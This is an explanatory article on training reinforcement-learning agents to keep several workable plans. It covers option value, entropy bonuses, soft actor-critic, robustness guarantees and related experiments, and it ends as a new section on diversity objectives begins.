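# Training AI agents to keep several workable plans and switch between them when conditions change

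## What does it mean for an agent to keep several plans available?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation (the state), picks an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores what just happened, and then observes again. Everything outside the agent is its environment, such as a simulated maze, a furnished room, or a collection of web pages and software tools. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. An agent seldom sees the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, in general terms, an agent that keeps an internal summary of its past observations, acts on that summary, and revises it with each new observation.

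Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of an agent's rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, a reward of 10 adds about 5.9 to the return after five steps and about 4.3 after eight. The optimal policy has the highest average return. So if an agent can reach its goal in either five steps or eight, it has a strong incentive to learn the five-step route but no incentive to remember the longer one.

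That works until something blocks the five-step route. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observed that training in a single environment tends to produce policies that perform very well there but are brittle in other environments, like a walker who has memorised only the shortest path through a forest. Such policies can fail after an environment shift, which is a change in the world, the tools or the agent's own body that alters which ways of doing the task still work. The shift can happen after training or in the middle of a task.

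The goal is an agent that can still achieve a result when its best route becomes unavailable. We can call this "option-preserving competence", though the term is not settled. The relevant work is spread across research on robustness (policies that hold up when conditions vary), diversity (sets of policies that behave differently from each other) and recovery (what an agent does after something has gone wrong).

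### Having another plan, noticing, switching

Kumar and colleagues describe the behaviour they want as "abandoning solutions that are no longer effective and adopting those that are". This behaviour involves three abilities, and an agent can have any one without the others.

The agent needs more than one plan. A plan here means a distinct way of completing a task, whether written out as steps or built into a policy by training. It is viable if it still completes the task acceptably under current conditions. The agent's repertoire is the set of distinct plans it has learned or stored. The plans need to be distinct because plans that share a weakness can fail together. Suppose each of two routes fails one day in ten. If the failures are independent, both routes fail on only one day in a hundred. If both fail only when the same bridge closes, they fail together one day in ten, and the second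 route adds no reliability.

The agent must also notice when its current plan has stopped working. Some failures are obvious, such as a locked door or an error message, but others give no signal. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forager that has to cope with both kinds. It follows one strategy at a time from an ordered list, moving to the next when the current one can offer no legal move or its time runs out. The time limit matters because an agent can wander around a dead end indefinitely while making legal moves.

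Finally, the agent has to switch, which here means changing to a different plan rather than trying the same one again. Having an alternative and detecting failure do not guarantee a good switch. Madani and colleagues gave one version of their forager two strategies, heading towards the smell of food and wandering at random, with a fixed five steps for each. The agent got stuck because it would leave a dead end, return to following the smell too early, and walk back in.

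Software engineers working on reliability made a similar division decades ago. In a technique called the recovery block, a program runs its preferred routine, checks the result with an acceptance test, and on failure runs an alternate routine written to do the same job. A report on the technique published by NASA (1983) adds that the program must restore the system state before the alternate runs, which means returning its memory to what it was before the preferred routine ran. An agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions this way. A robot that has driven into a ditch must get out before it can take another route. Recovery, for an agent, therefore means getting back to a state from which it can complete the task, and then completing it.

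Psychologists have a similar scheme for people. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes Bonanno and Burton's framework, in which regulating emotion flexibly requires sensitivity to what a situation demands, a diverse repertoire of strategies, and responsiveness to feedback. The parallel is loose, but an agent with many plans, like a person with many strategies, may still use the wrong one or persist with it too long.

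### Tolerating, replanning and retraining

Several other approaches also produce agents that cope with change, and it is easy to run them together with this one.

One way to handle changing conditions is to train a single policy that tolerates disturbance. *Learning Robust Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues, 2018) describes robust reinforcement learning as seeking policies with strong guarantees even when there is serious uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions. A walking robot with this kind of robustness stays upright when someone shoves it by correcting for the shove while keeping the same gait. But if the gait depends on four working legs and one stops moving, there may be no correction that works, and then the robot needs a different gait.

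A single policy can contain several plans and move between them as the state changes, because a policy can specify an action for every state. The difference between having one plan and having several therefore lies in how the agent behaves and how it is trained, rather than in the number of policies. Designers usually make an agent tolerant of change by training it on many variants of the environment or against an adversary that disturbs it. Kumar and colleagues object that the first approach requires someone to specify the variations in advance, and that the second can make the agent too pessimistic and reduce its performance. They propose instead that the agent learn several solutions in the one environment available. This still depends on luck or foresight, because the variety the agent happens to learn must match the changes it later meets.

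Another approach is to make a new plan when the old one fails. An agent with a model of its environment, such as a map, can compute a new route without having stored it beforehand. Sutton ran an early test of this in 1990, described in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. His agents learned a short path through a maze. After 1,000 time steps, he closed that path, opened a longer one, and ran the agents for another 2,000 steps. He averaged the results over 50 runs. Two versions of his system reliably found the longer path after about 800 steps. A third, Dyna-AHC, earned almost no further reward.

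Dyna-AHC failed even though it also had a learned model and practised on it, taking ten imagined steps for every real one. This was probably because it drew its imagined moves from the same policy as its real ones, and that policy had settled on the short path. The successful versions imagined moves at random. The longer path did not exist until the short one closed, so none of these agents could have had it in a repertoire. The successful ones found a new plan rather than remembering an old one.

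Madani and colleagues compared following a remembered route with replanning from a remembered map. Their forager crosses a grid of 15 by 15 cells from the centre to food in a corner, a trip of at least 14 steps, and can see only the cells next to it. One version remembers the previous day's route. Another remembers where it saw barriers and food, and computes a route from this imperfect map. Both explore the least-visited cells when their main strategy fails. When nothing changed and every move went as intended, the route-follower averaged 39 steps a trip and the map-user 18. The researchers then moved about a tenth of the barriers each day and gave each move a 2% chance of error. The averages rose to 209 steps for the route-follower and 80 for the map-user, compared with 15.5 for a reference agent with complete knowledge.

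Remembering only one route works poorly when barriers move, but that is a reason to remember several, and the experiment did not include an agent with several good routes. The agent with a map also lost track of its position as movement errors became more frequent, and eventually did worse than an agent that followed immediate cues and otherwise wandered. Planning afresh is attractive when the agent has an accurate model and time to compute, but stored plans are useful if it lacks either, as when a robot is already falling over.

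The remaining approach is retraining, in which the agent fails and then learns the changed task from new experience. This can take a very long time. Madani and colleagues tried a deep Q-network, a standard method in which a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action. On an empty grid where nothing changed, it averaged 80 steps a trip over 20 days, and needed 200 days to bring the average down to 20. With barriers on a tenth of the cells, learning became unstable, and some trips took tens of thousands of steps. Moving the barriers from day to day made such long trips more common. These results are for one network on a small problem, and better learners exist. Even so, retraining is little help to an agent that must finish a delivery today.

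### Plans the agent knows and plans the world still allows

A traveller has to cross a river and can take one of two roads. The direct road leads to a bridge, but once on that road the traveller cannot turn back. The slower road leads to a junction, from which the traveller can reach either the same bridge or a ferry.

An agent halfway down the direct road may know about the ferry, but if the bridge is shut, that knowledge is useless because the agent can no longer get to the junction. A second agent, at the junction, could still take the ferry but has never learned that it exists. Both agents fail to cross and would look the same in a record of arrivals, but they need different remedies. More varied training would help the second agent. The first already knows enough, but it needed to make a different choice before committing to the direct road.

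This distinction comes up often in tests of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes tasks that form a strict chain, so any fault leaves the agent with no alternative path. Other tasks in the same benchmark offer more than one path through the tools, so the agent can switch to another if one breaks. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes another benchmark, Bench2Robust, in which the right response to a tool failure may be to try again, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognise that no path remains.

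Recognising that no workable plan remains should count as competent behaviour. *AgentHeal* (2026), a study of web agents that lose access to a page they need, makes a good case for this. When the blocked page is the only source of the information, the agent should report that it cannot finish. If it insists on completing the task, it will make up an answer or resort to an unsafe workaround. In an intermediate case, a substitute page exists but is out of date or covers only part of the question, so it does not give the agent a viable second plan.

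Research on switching can assume that alternatives are always available. In reinforcement learning, an "option" (here called an RL option) is a multi-step behaviour with its own policy and stopping rule. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) presents a method that makes an agent persist with an RL option while it remains valuable and drop it when a better one appears. The method assumes that every RL option is available in every state. The paper acknowledges that in practical settings the agent would need to predict which RL options apply and handle states with no alternative, which is the situation of the traveller on the direct road.

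### What a spare plan is worth

In the river crossing example, suppose the direct road gives a reward of 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, while the road through the junction gives 9 whether the agent crosses by bridge or by ferry. Suppose also, for now, that the agent gets no news of the bridge before setting out. If the bridge closes with probability *p*, the direct road gives an average reward of 10(1 − *p*). This equals the junction's 9 when *p* is 0.1, and the junction is better at any higher *p*. At *p* = 0.2, the direct road averages only 8, even though it would be the better choice on four days out of five.

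In this version of the story, the advantage of the junction road is safety, which is not enough to give it option value in the economists' sense. The ferry always runs, so an agent that knew only the ferry route could still collect its 9 every day.

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model in its simplest form. A landowner must decide whether to develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. The future benefits of developing and of preserving are uncertain, but they will be known before a second decision next period. Because development is irreversible, only an owner who waits can then choose whichever use has turned out better.

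Let A and B be the uncertain future benefits of preserving and of developing, and let E stand for the average over what might happen. An owner who waits, and learns, can expect E[max(A, B)] from the second period. An owner who waits but fixes the second-period choice today, on present averages, can expect only max(E[A], E[B]). The option value is the difference:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts cannot do worse on average than choosing before. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, and the OECD still uses that name.

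Suppose the agent in the river example learns whether the bridge is open before it sets out. If it knows both roads, it can take the direct one when the bridge is open and the other when it is shut, earning 10(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 10 − *p* on average. The option value is this average minus the best average it could earn by committing to one road in advance. That difference is 9*p* when *p* is at most 0.1, and 1 − *p* above that.

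| Chance that the bridge is shut | Direct road only | Junction road only | Both roads, with news before departure | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 9 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The middle row illustrates a point from *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), which studies choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Kreps allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone, which is impossible if a set is worth only as much as its best member. He showed that someone with such preferences behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes. With *p* at 0.1, each road alone is worth 9 and the pair is worth 9.9. The uncertainty here is about the bridge rather than the traveller's tastes, but the reasoning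 has the same structure.

A reinforcement learning agent may not know which reward it should pursue, much as a person may be uncertain about their tastes. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) notes that agents that take fewer irreversible actions remain able to pursue any of several possible rewards later. However, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues that keeping options open is also linked to seeking power.

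Fisher stresses that the option has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting. Without news of closures, the right-hand column of the table falls to zero in every row, however many roads the agent knows. If the bridge is shut one day in ten and the agent hears of only half the closures, it averages 9.45 and gets exactly half of the possible gain. Having several plans is therefore worth little to an agent that is bad at noticing changes. Missing a closure lowers the payoff by 9, while a false alarm, which sends the agent to the ferry when the bridge is open, lowers it by 1.

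The table also shows when a spare plan is a waste. A second route adds nothing to the agent's earnings if the bridge never shuts, or if it is always shut, since the ferry route alone will then do. Keeping a spare plan also means that someone must pay for extra training or that the agent must spend time practising a worse route. Suppose that keeping both routes lowers earnings by 0.3 a trip. Then doing so is worthwhile only if the chance of a closure is between about one in thirty and seven in ten.

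Sutton measured a loss of this kind in one of the two agents that had succeeded in his blocked maze. This agent received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried in a long while. In another experiment, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the familiar long path in place, and only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. Before the shortcut opened, however, that agent earned reward slightly more slowly because it kept making detours to check on things that had not changed. Sutton concluded that it would eventually do worse than the same system without the bonus in a static environment, but far better in a changing one. He suggested that another learning process might adjust how much the agent explores to how variable the environment is.

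That suggestion assumes that conditions vary during training, which they often do not. The bridge may stay open throughout training and close for the first time a year later. An agent that maximises its return in training then belongs in the top row of the table, where the direct road gives a reward of 10, the other route gives 9, and the spare plan is worth nothing. It will learn the direct road and ignore the ferry, which is correct by the measure its designers chose. If they expect closures later, they have to give the agent a reason to learn the ferry beyond the reward for crossing the river.

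## Does rewarding randomness keep alternative plans alive?

One way to make an agent learn to take the ferry is to give it an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading its choices over several actions. The agent will then take this slower route now and then, and so keep practising it. Many standard algorithms already include an entropy bonus, usually to help the agent explore during training, so it would be convenient if the same bonus also left the agent with several workable plans.

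Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent no lasting reason to be random. If a policy takes a route worth 10 with probability *q* and a route worth 9 otherwise, its average return is 9 + *q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. More generally, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) state in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that when the agent can see the whole state, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single fixed action in each state. If two routes tie, using only one is as good as any mixture, so the objective gives the agent no reason to keep using both. The agent also learns from its own behaviour, so it gathers less data about routes it takes less often, and an early preference can become hard to reverse.

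### How the bonus works

The entropy of a policy in state *s* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

It is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms that most algorithms use. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

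J(π) = E[Σ (r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)))]

The weight α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. At α = 0, the agent maximizes reward alone, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the size of α relative to the rewards matters, so multiplying α and all the rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

The agent also collects the entropy bonus at later steps, so it has to plan for it. The soft value Q(s, a) of action a in state s is the total reward the agent can expect from taking it, plus the expected later entropy bonuses. The best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Actions with similar soft values get similar probabilities, and an action with a much lower soft value than the rest gets almost none.

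Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best-known algorithm for this objective. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), a comparison of controllers for a two-armed space robot, sets out a common version. One neural network, the actor, is the policy. Two others, the critics, estimate soft values. The agent stores its experience and repeatedly draws batches from it. For each stored step, the algorithm computes a target:

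y = r + γ (min(Q₁, Q₂)(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′))

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action that the current policy might take there. The algorithm averages the target over such actions and moves both critics towards it. The target uses the lower of the critics' two estimates to guard against overestimating future rewards. The last term is large when a′ is unlikely, and its average over actions is α times the policy's entropy.

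The algorithm then updates the actor to favour actions that the critics rate highly, with a penalty for becoming too deterministic. Designers usually set a target entropy and let the algorithm tune α, raising it when the policy is too deterministic and lowering it when the policy is too random, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, the actor usually produces a bell curve, described by a mean and a spread. A bell curve has only one peak, so it is poorly suited to a sharp choice between two actions, such as steering left or right around an obstacle. The actor can still follow different routes, since small random deviations add up over many steps.

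### Two routes, one of them shut

Suppose an agent knows two routes, with returns of 10 and 9, in a deterministic environment. The rule for single actions then implies that the agent takes each path with probability proportional to exp(return/α), a result Eysenbach and Levine give for α = 1. The agent therefore takes the better route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)).

| α | Share of trips on the better route | Average return, both routes open | Success rate if the better route shuts |
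|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 10.00 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 9.88 | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 9.73 | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 9.62 | 38% |
| 10 | 52% | 9.52 | 48% |

The last column assumes that the policy doesn't change after training. At α = 1, the agent gets through on 27% of attempts after the closure, compared with 0% for a deterministic agent. It still heads for the closed route on the other 73%, however long the closure lasts, because it keeps sampling routes with the same probabilities instead of switching to the open one. Raising α can't take the success rate above 50%, because the bonus never makes the agent favour the route that was worse in training.

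If the agent doesn't know whether the bridge is closed, the mixture also earns no more on average than always taking the better route. If the bridge is shut on three days in ten, the α = 1 mixture averages 7.5, while always taking the ferry earns 9. The option value described earlier came from choosing after learning the conditions, and a random choice doesn't use that information.

Randomness does help an agent that can try again but cannot remember which paths failed. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) study an agent that repeats a task with the same fixed policy until it succeeds, without knowing in advance which path will work. If the policy takes the right path with probability *q*, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average. The policy that minimises the expected number of attempts picks each path with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is the right one. They show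 that maximum-entropy training produces this policy if the reward has a suitable form.

Suppose exactly one route is open: the bridge nine times in ten, and the ferry otherwise. Under the square-root rule, the agent tries the bridge on 75% of attempts and needs 1.6 attempts on average. An agent that always tries the bridge never succeeds when only the ferry is open. One that switches to the ferry after failing at the bridge needs an average of 1.1 attempts. Random choice can therefore substitute for noticing a failure and switching, but it takes more attempts on average.

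Even this benefit can be lost if the policy is made deterministic after training. Eysenbach and Levine observe that many papers train a random policy with the bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. In the two-route example, the deterministic version always takes the better route, so it never succeeds after that route closes, whatever the value of α.

### A guarantee and its conditions

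The case for the entropy bonus does not rest on intuition alone. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that it protects against certain changes in the world. They imagine an adversary who can alter the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state after each action. The adversary picks the worst dynamics p̃ from an allowed set, and the theorem puts a floor under the result:

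min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T)

Here J is the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1, p is the dynamics during training, T is the number of steps in a task, and r̄ is a modified reward. The right-hand side depends only on the training environment, so an agent that raises it in training also raises a lower bound on a worst-case objective.

The proof starts by turning a change in dynamics into a change in reward. If a good outcome becomes half as likely, it contributes half as much to the average, much as if its reward had been halved. Next, Eysenbach and Levine replace the limit on the adversary's changes with a penalty for making them. They then work out the adversary's best response to this penalty, and the resulting expression contains the entropy of the policy's actions.

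The limit ε applies to the adversary's changes in total, so the adversary can make large changes in a few places or small ones in many. For discrete actions, ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the task. A policy that averages half a unit of entropy per step over 20 steps therefore has an ε of at least 10. A larger α makes the policy more random, so it tolerates a larger set of changes.

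The guarantee comes with a condition on the reward. To protect performance on a reward r, the agent must train on a pessimistic version of it:

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a)

The logarithm requires positive rewards and shrinks the differences between large ones. The second term favours places where the environment itself is unpredictable, and computing it generally requires knowledge of the dynamics. If we treat the choice between the two routes as a single decision whose outcome involves no chance, only the logarithm matters. At α = 1, the agent then takes the routes in the ratio 10 to 9, or 53% to 47%, instead of 73% to 27%. If the agent trains on the plain reward instead, the guarantee applies to a different reward.

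The theorem also covers only some kinds of change. Its measure of change compares how likely each transition was in training with how likely it is afterwards, and becomes infinite if a transition the agent relied on is now impossible. Taken literally, this means the guarantee can cover a bridge that has become unreliable but not one that is completely closed, however random the policy is.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier formulations left out either α or the adversary's budget, ε. Their result for changes in reward includes both. The guaranteed return is the ordinary average return, minus ε, minus α times the gap between the policy's entropy and the highest possible entropy. The guarantee is therefore lower when the policy must tolerate larger changes.

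They also prove that no bonus based only on the policy and the training dynamics can exactly reproduce the worst-case return under changed dynamics. If every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics doesn't affect the return, so the correct adjustment is zero. An entropy bonus ignores the reward and is generally not zero in this case.

### What happened when researchers moved the obstacles

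Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea by training two agents to push a puck to a goal with a simulated robot arm. Both agents used the same code, with α, the weight on randomness, set to 0.01 for the maximum-entropy agent and 0.00001 for the ordinary one. They trained with no obstacle. The researchers then placed three 3 cm wide blocks roughly across the middle of the direct path and ran each agent for 100 episodes. The ordinary agent had learned one route and almost always hit the blocks, while the maximum-entropy agent had learned many and often went around them.

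The result supports the claim that an entropy bonus can produce alternative routes, at least on an open table. Many directions work about equally well there, so a modest α is enough to keep several routes in use. The agent did not need to notice the blocks because some of the routes it was already taking happened to miss them.

Three other tests involved changes that an agent might handle by correcting its movements:

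- In the middle of a push, at step 20, they knocked the puck in a random direction. All the agents did well without the knock, but only the one with the largest α coped with the larger displacements.
- A robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the hole position that would defeat each policy. Eysenbach (2021), in a blog post also titled *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, reports that both agents always succeeded when the hole moved by 1 cm or less. With shifts of up to 2 cm, the maximum-entropy agent succeeded in 95% of trials and the ordinary agent almost never. Beyond that, neither could do the task.
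- On simulated walking robots with altered masses, maximum-entropy training with a large α did about as well as two methods designed for robustness, or better. Those methods train the agent against an adversary and are more complicated to run.

These tests are better evidence of robustness than of a repertoire of plans. An agent that acts randomly during training often drifts slightly off course and has to correct, so it has practice dealing with disturbances like a knocked puck or a displaced hole. Its recovery is more like a walking robot absorbing a shove than one changing its gait.

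Eysenbach and Levine tested whether random movement of any kind could explain the puck result, using a two-dimensional navigation task with penalized regions near the start. The maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past those regions and more randomly afterwards, and it often got around an L-shaped obstacle that they added for the test. Adding random noise to the ordinary agent's actions could also get it around the obstacle, but only with noise that sent it into the penalized regions.

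### Twenty bits and one route

The entropy bonus rewards random actions, which need not lead to different plans. Suppose a route has 20 steps, and at each step the agent can choose between two actions with the same effect, such as pressing a button with the left or right hand. If it chooses each action with equal probability, it has 20 bits of entropy but only one route. Now suppose the agent reaches a single fork, after which every step is fixed. If it takes each branch with equal probability, it has two routes but only one bit of entropy. The maximum-entropy objective gives the first agent a bonus twenty times as large as the second agent's.

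The irrelevant choices can even crowd out a better plan. Suppose they all lie on the route worth 9, while the route worth 10 has none. The agent then has about a million ways to take the worse route, and the path rule gives weight to each of them. At α = 1, the agent takes the worse route on 99.9997% of trips. At α = 0.1, which was low enough in the earlier table to make it almost deterministic, it still takes the worse route on 98% of trips. If that route then closes, the agent is nearly helpless, even though its entropy looked high throughout training.

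Automatic tuning does not solve this because it usually targets average entropy across states. An agent can meet that target by making harmless variations at each step while still choosing the same plan every time. Soft Options Critic applies entropy bonuses to RL options, so some of the randomness affects longer stretches of behaviour.

Ashlag and colleagues instead reward the entropy of the states an agent visits. In the example, interchangeable actions add nothing to this entropy because they lead to the same states. Splitting trips evenly between two equally long routes with no states in common adds exactly one bit. They say that rewarding action entropy spreads randomness along a single dominant path, which leaves the agent vulnerable when something large blocks that path.

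They compared the two bonuses on a puck-pushing task and on small grid mazes, with 25 training runs for each method and 200 test episodes for each policy. For each kind of bonus, they chose the largest weight that reduced the return in the original environment by less than 5%. When they put a wall between the puck and its goal, or a large wall in the maze, agents with the state bonus succeeded substantially more often than agents with only the action bonus. When they scattered small obstacles evenly over the maze, both bonuses helped, the action bonus slightly more.

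This qualifies the earlier puck-pushing result without contradicting it. Action entropy can produce several routes, but if the designer will give up only a little ordinary performance, the routes may not vary enough for the agent to get past a large obstacle. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of state entropy, because the agents with the state bonus also kept some action entropy to stabilize training.

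State entropy is also harder to estimate than action entropy. With the usual method, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of sampled trajectories and D is the number of dimensions in the state. Halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with four times for action entropy. In the experiments, state entropy lost most of its advantage over action entropy when each estimate used only four trajectories. Performance in the original environment barely changed, so testing only there would not have revealed the loss.

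When state entropy is estimated from a single trajectory, the bonus can reduce the diversity of plans it was meant to encourage. The agent maximises the bonus by always following the longest path that visits the most states, leaving it with one slow plan. State entropy is closer to plan diversity than action entropy is, but it measures where the agent goes, not how many separate ways it can succeed.

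### A preference for room to manoeuvre

The entropy bonus also affects which situations an agent seeks out, which matters when a route does not allow it to turn back. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) interprets a policy's cumulative entropy as a rough count of the safe actions available to it in the long run. An agent rewarded for this entropy tends to avoid states with few viable actions. As the bonus grows, the agent stays further from danger and takes longer to reach the target.

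In the river example, the direct road gives a reward of 10 and offers no choices. The junction offers a bridge and a ferry, each worth 9. Choosing evenly between them adds an entropy bonus of 0.69α, so reaching the junction is worth 9 + 0.69α, which exceeds 10 once α is above 1.44. The agent then prefers the road that leaves two ways across, even if the bridge has never closed in training. This is the strongest reason to expect entropy to preserve options, because the bonus affects the agent's decision before the irreversible step.

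However, the bonus rewards random choice among many equally bad actions as much as among many good ones. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small example. An agent first chooses between two states. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. To maximise reward, the agent should go to the good state and choose an action in the middle tenth.

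With α = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the soft value is −0.603 for going to the good state and −0.304 for going to the bad state. The maximum-entropy agent therefore prefers certain failure, because it is rewarded for randomness and can choose freely among the ways to fail. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the example, it learned to go to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

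More training would not help, since the bad choice is optimal under the objective. Zhang and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any task with continuous actions, they can add states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task.

The result of the toy example depends on the penalty for failure. If every action in the bad state earned slightly less than −1.3 instead of −1, the good state would have the higher soft value. This fits the finding in *Viability of Future Actions* that entropy produces safe behaviour when the penalties for breaking constraints are large enough. The designer must therefore know which outcomes count as failure and penalise them enough for the chosen α, since a penalty that works at one α may be too small at a higher one.

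### Tasks that need precision

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in more realistic tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone by controlling each rotor separately, and controlling a four-legged robot. In these tasks, only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments. On the drone task, soft actor-critic learned well with a simplified model of the physics but failed with a realistic one.

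Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on three other tasks, including one in which a wall stands between the agent and its goal. The PPO agent kept heading for the point directly in front of the wall because it earned reward for getting closer to the goal. As its policy narrowed, it became less likely to discover a way around. The entropy bonus kept soft actor-critic exploring until it found one. The bonus can therefore be essential for finding an alternative in training but harmful when the agent has to carry out a plan exactly.

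To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained critics with and without entropy in the critics' targets. Their modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, used the values learned without entropy wherever the two sets of values disagreed strongly about the available actions. The table shows average scores. Higher is better, so a negative score closer to zero is an improvement.

| Method | Vehicle | Drone | One-legged hopping robot |
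|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, fixed α | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatically tuned α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

Tuning a single α helped on the vehicle and hurt on the other two tasks. Adjusting state by state helped on both tasks where soft actor-critic had struggled, but slightly lowered the hopping robot's average. The evidence is stronger for the drone than for the vehicle, where the improvement was about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Zhang and colleagues do not propose the method for general use, because reliably comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic when there are many possible actions.

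These failures are consistent with the navigation test, in which a maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past penalized regions. An agent can lower its randomness in a state that requires precision and still have a reason to avoid that state. In the toy example, the agent would have acted precisely in the good state if it had gone there, but the bonus distorted its earlier choice between the two states.

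### More robust, but for another reason

An entropy bonus may also make an agent more robust without the agent keeping any alternative plans. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained PPO to control two chaotic systems: the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves. They trained ten policies on each system at each of five levels of entropy bonus, including none. They then added noise to the agents' observations and measured how much performance fell.

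On the Lorenz system, policies trained with more entropy generally lost less performance. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, more entropy helped only up to a point, and the largest entropy bonus made the policies more fragile again. More entropy therefore doesn't reliably make policies more robust, even to small disturbances.

The bonus for randomness fell steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training, after which every agent had the same ordinary objective. Any protection that remained at the end therefore did not come from a continuing reward for randomness. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights, which is associated with responding less sharply to small changes in input. That would explain their tolerance of noise, but it isn't evidence that they had learned a second way to do the task.

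### Turning the temperature down

Work from 2026 still treats entropy mainly as a training aid that designers reduce as the agent improves. For discrete actions, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target entropy on a schedule from 89% of the maximum to 8.9%. If every state had two actions and the same entropy, the agent would go from choosing the less likely action about 31% of the time to about 1%. A language model's entropy can fall in a similar way during reinforcement learning without anyone scheduling it.

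For continuous actions, the target in the same paper falls from −1 to −1.9 per dimension of the action. Entropy can be negative here because it depends on the width of a distribution. If each dimension runs from −1 to 1, the change is equivalent to going from choosing uniformly over 18% of the range to choosing uniformly over 7%. Lowering the target makes sense for an agent that will work in the environment it trained in, but it is a poor way to preserve alternative plans, because they fade just as the agent becomes competent enough to learn them properly.

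Some designers set a minimum for α. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, tunes α automatically but never lets it fall below 0.018. Whether such a minimum keeps alternative plans in use depends on the gap between their returns. In the two-route example, where the returns differ by 1, an agent with an α of 0.018 would choose the worse route with a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion. If the returns differed by only 0.01, the agent would still choose the worse route on 36% of trips.

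Choosing the type of randomness that is easiest to tune can also make it harder to keep alternative plans alive. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) compared policies whose randomness varies with the state against policies with the same amount of randomness in every state. Uniform randomness, with an entropy bonus for the actor, generally performed well and was easier to tune. But an agent with uniform randomness can't vary its choice of route widely at a fork and then move precisely across a narrow bridge.

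## How can an agent be trained to find distinct solutions to one task?

An entropy bonus leaves the agent's alternatives mixed in one random policy, with no way to select a particular one. Labeling each plan solves this. The policy network receives a code, z, alongside the state, so the rule for choosing actions becomes π(a|s, z). In the simplest version, z is a whole number from 1 to 5. The training program draws a number at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task) and keeps it until the end. A single network then contains five policies, and the agent changes plan by changing the number.

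The code alone doesn't make the five policies different. An agent that trains only on the reward for crossing the river can learn to take the bridge whatever the code is. The agent also needs a diversity objective, a training term that rewards a set of policies for behaving differently from one another.

### Guessing the code from the behaviour

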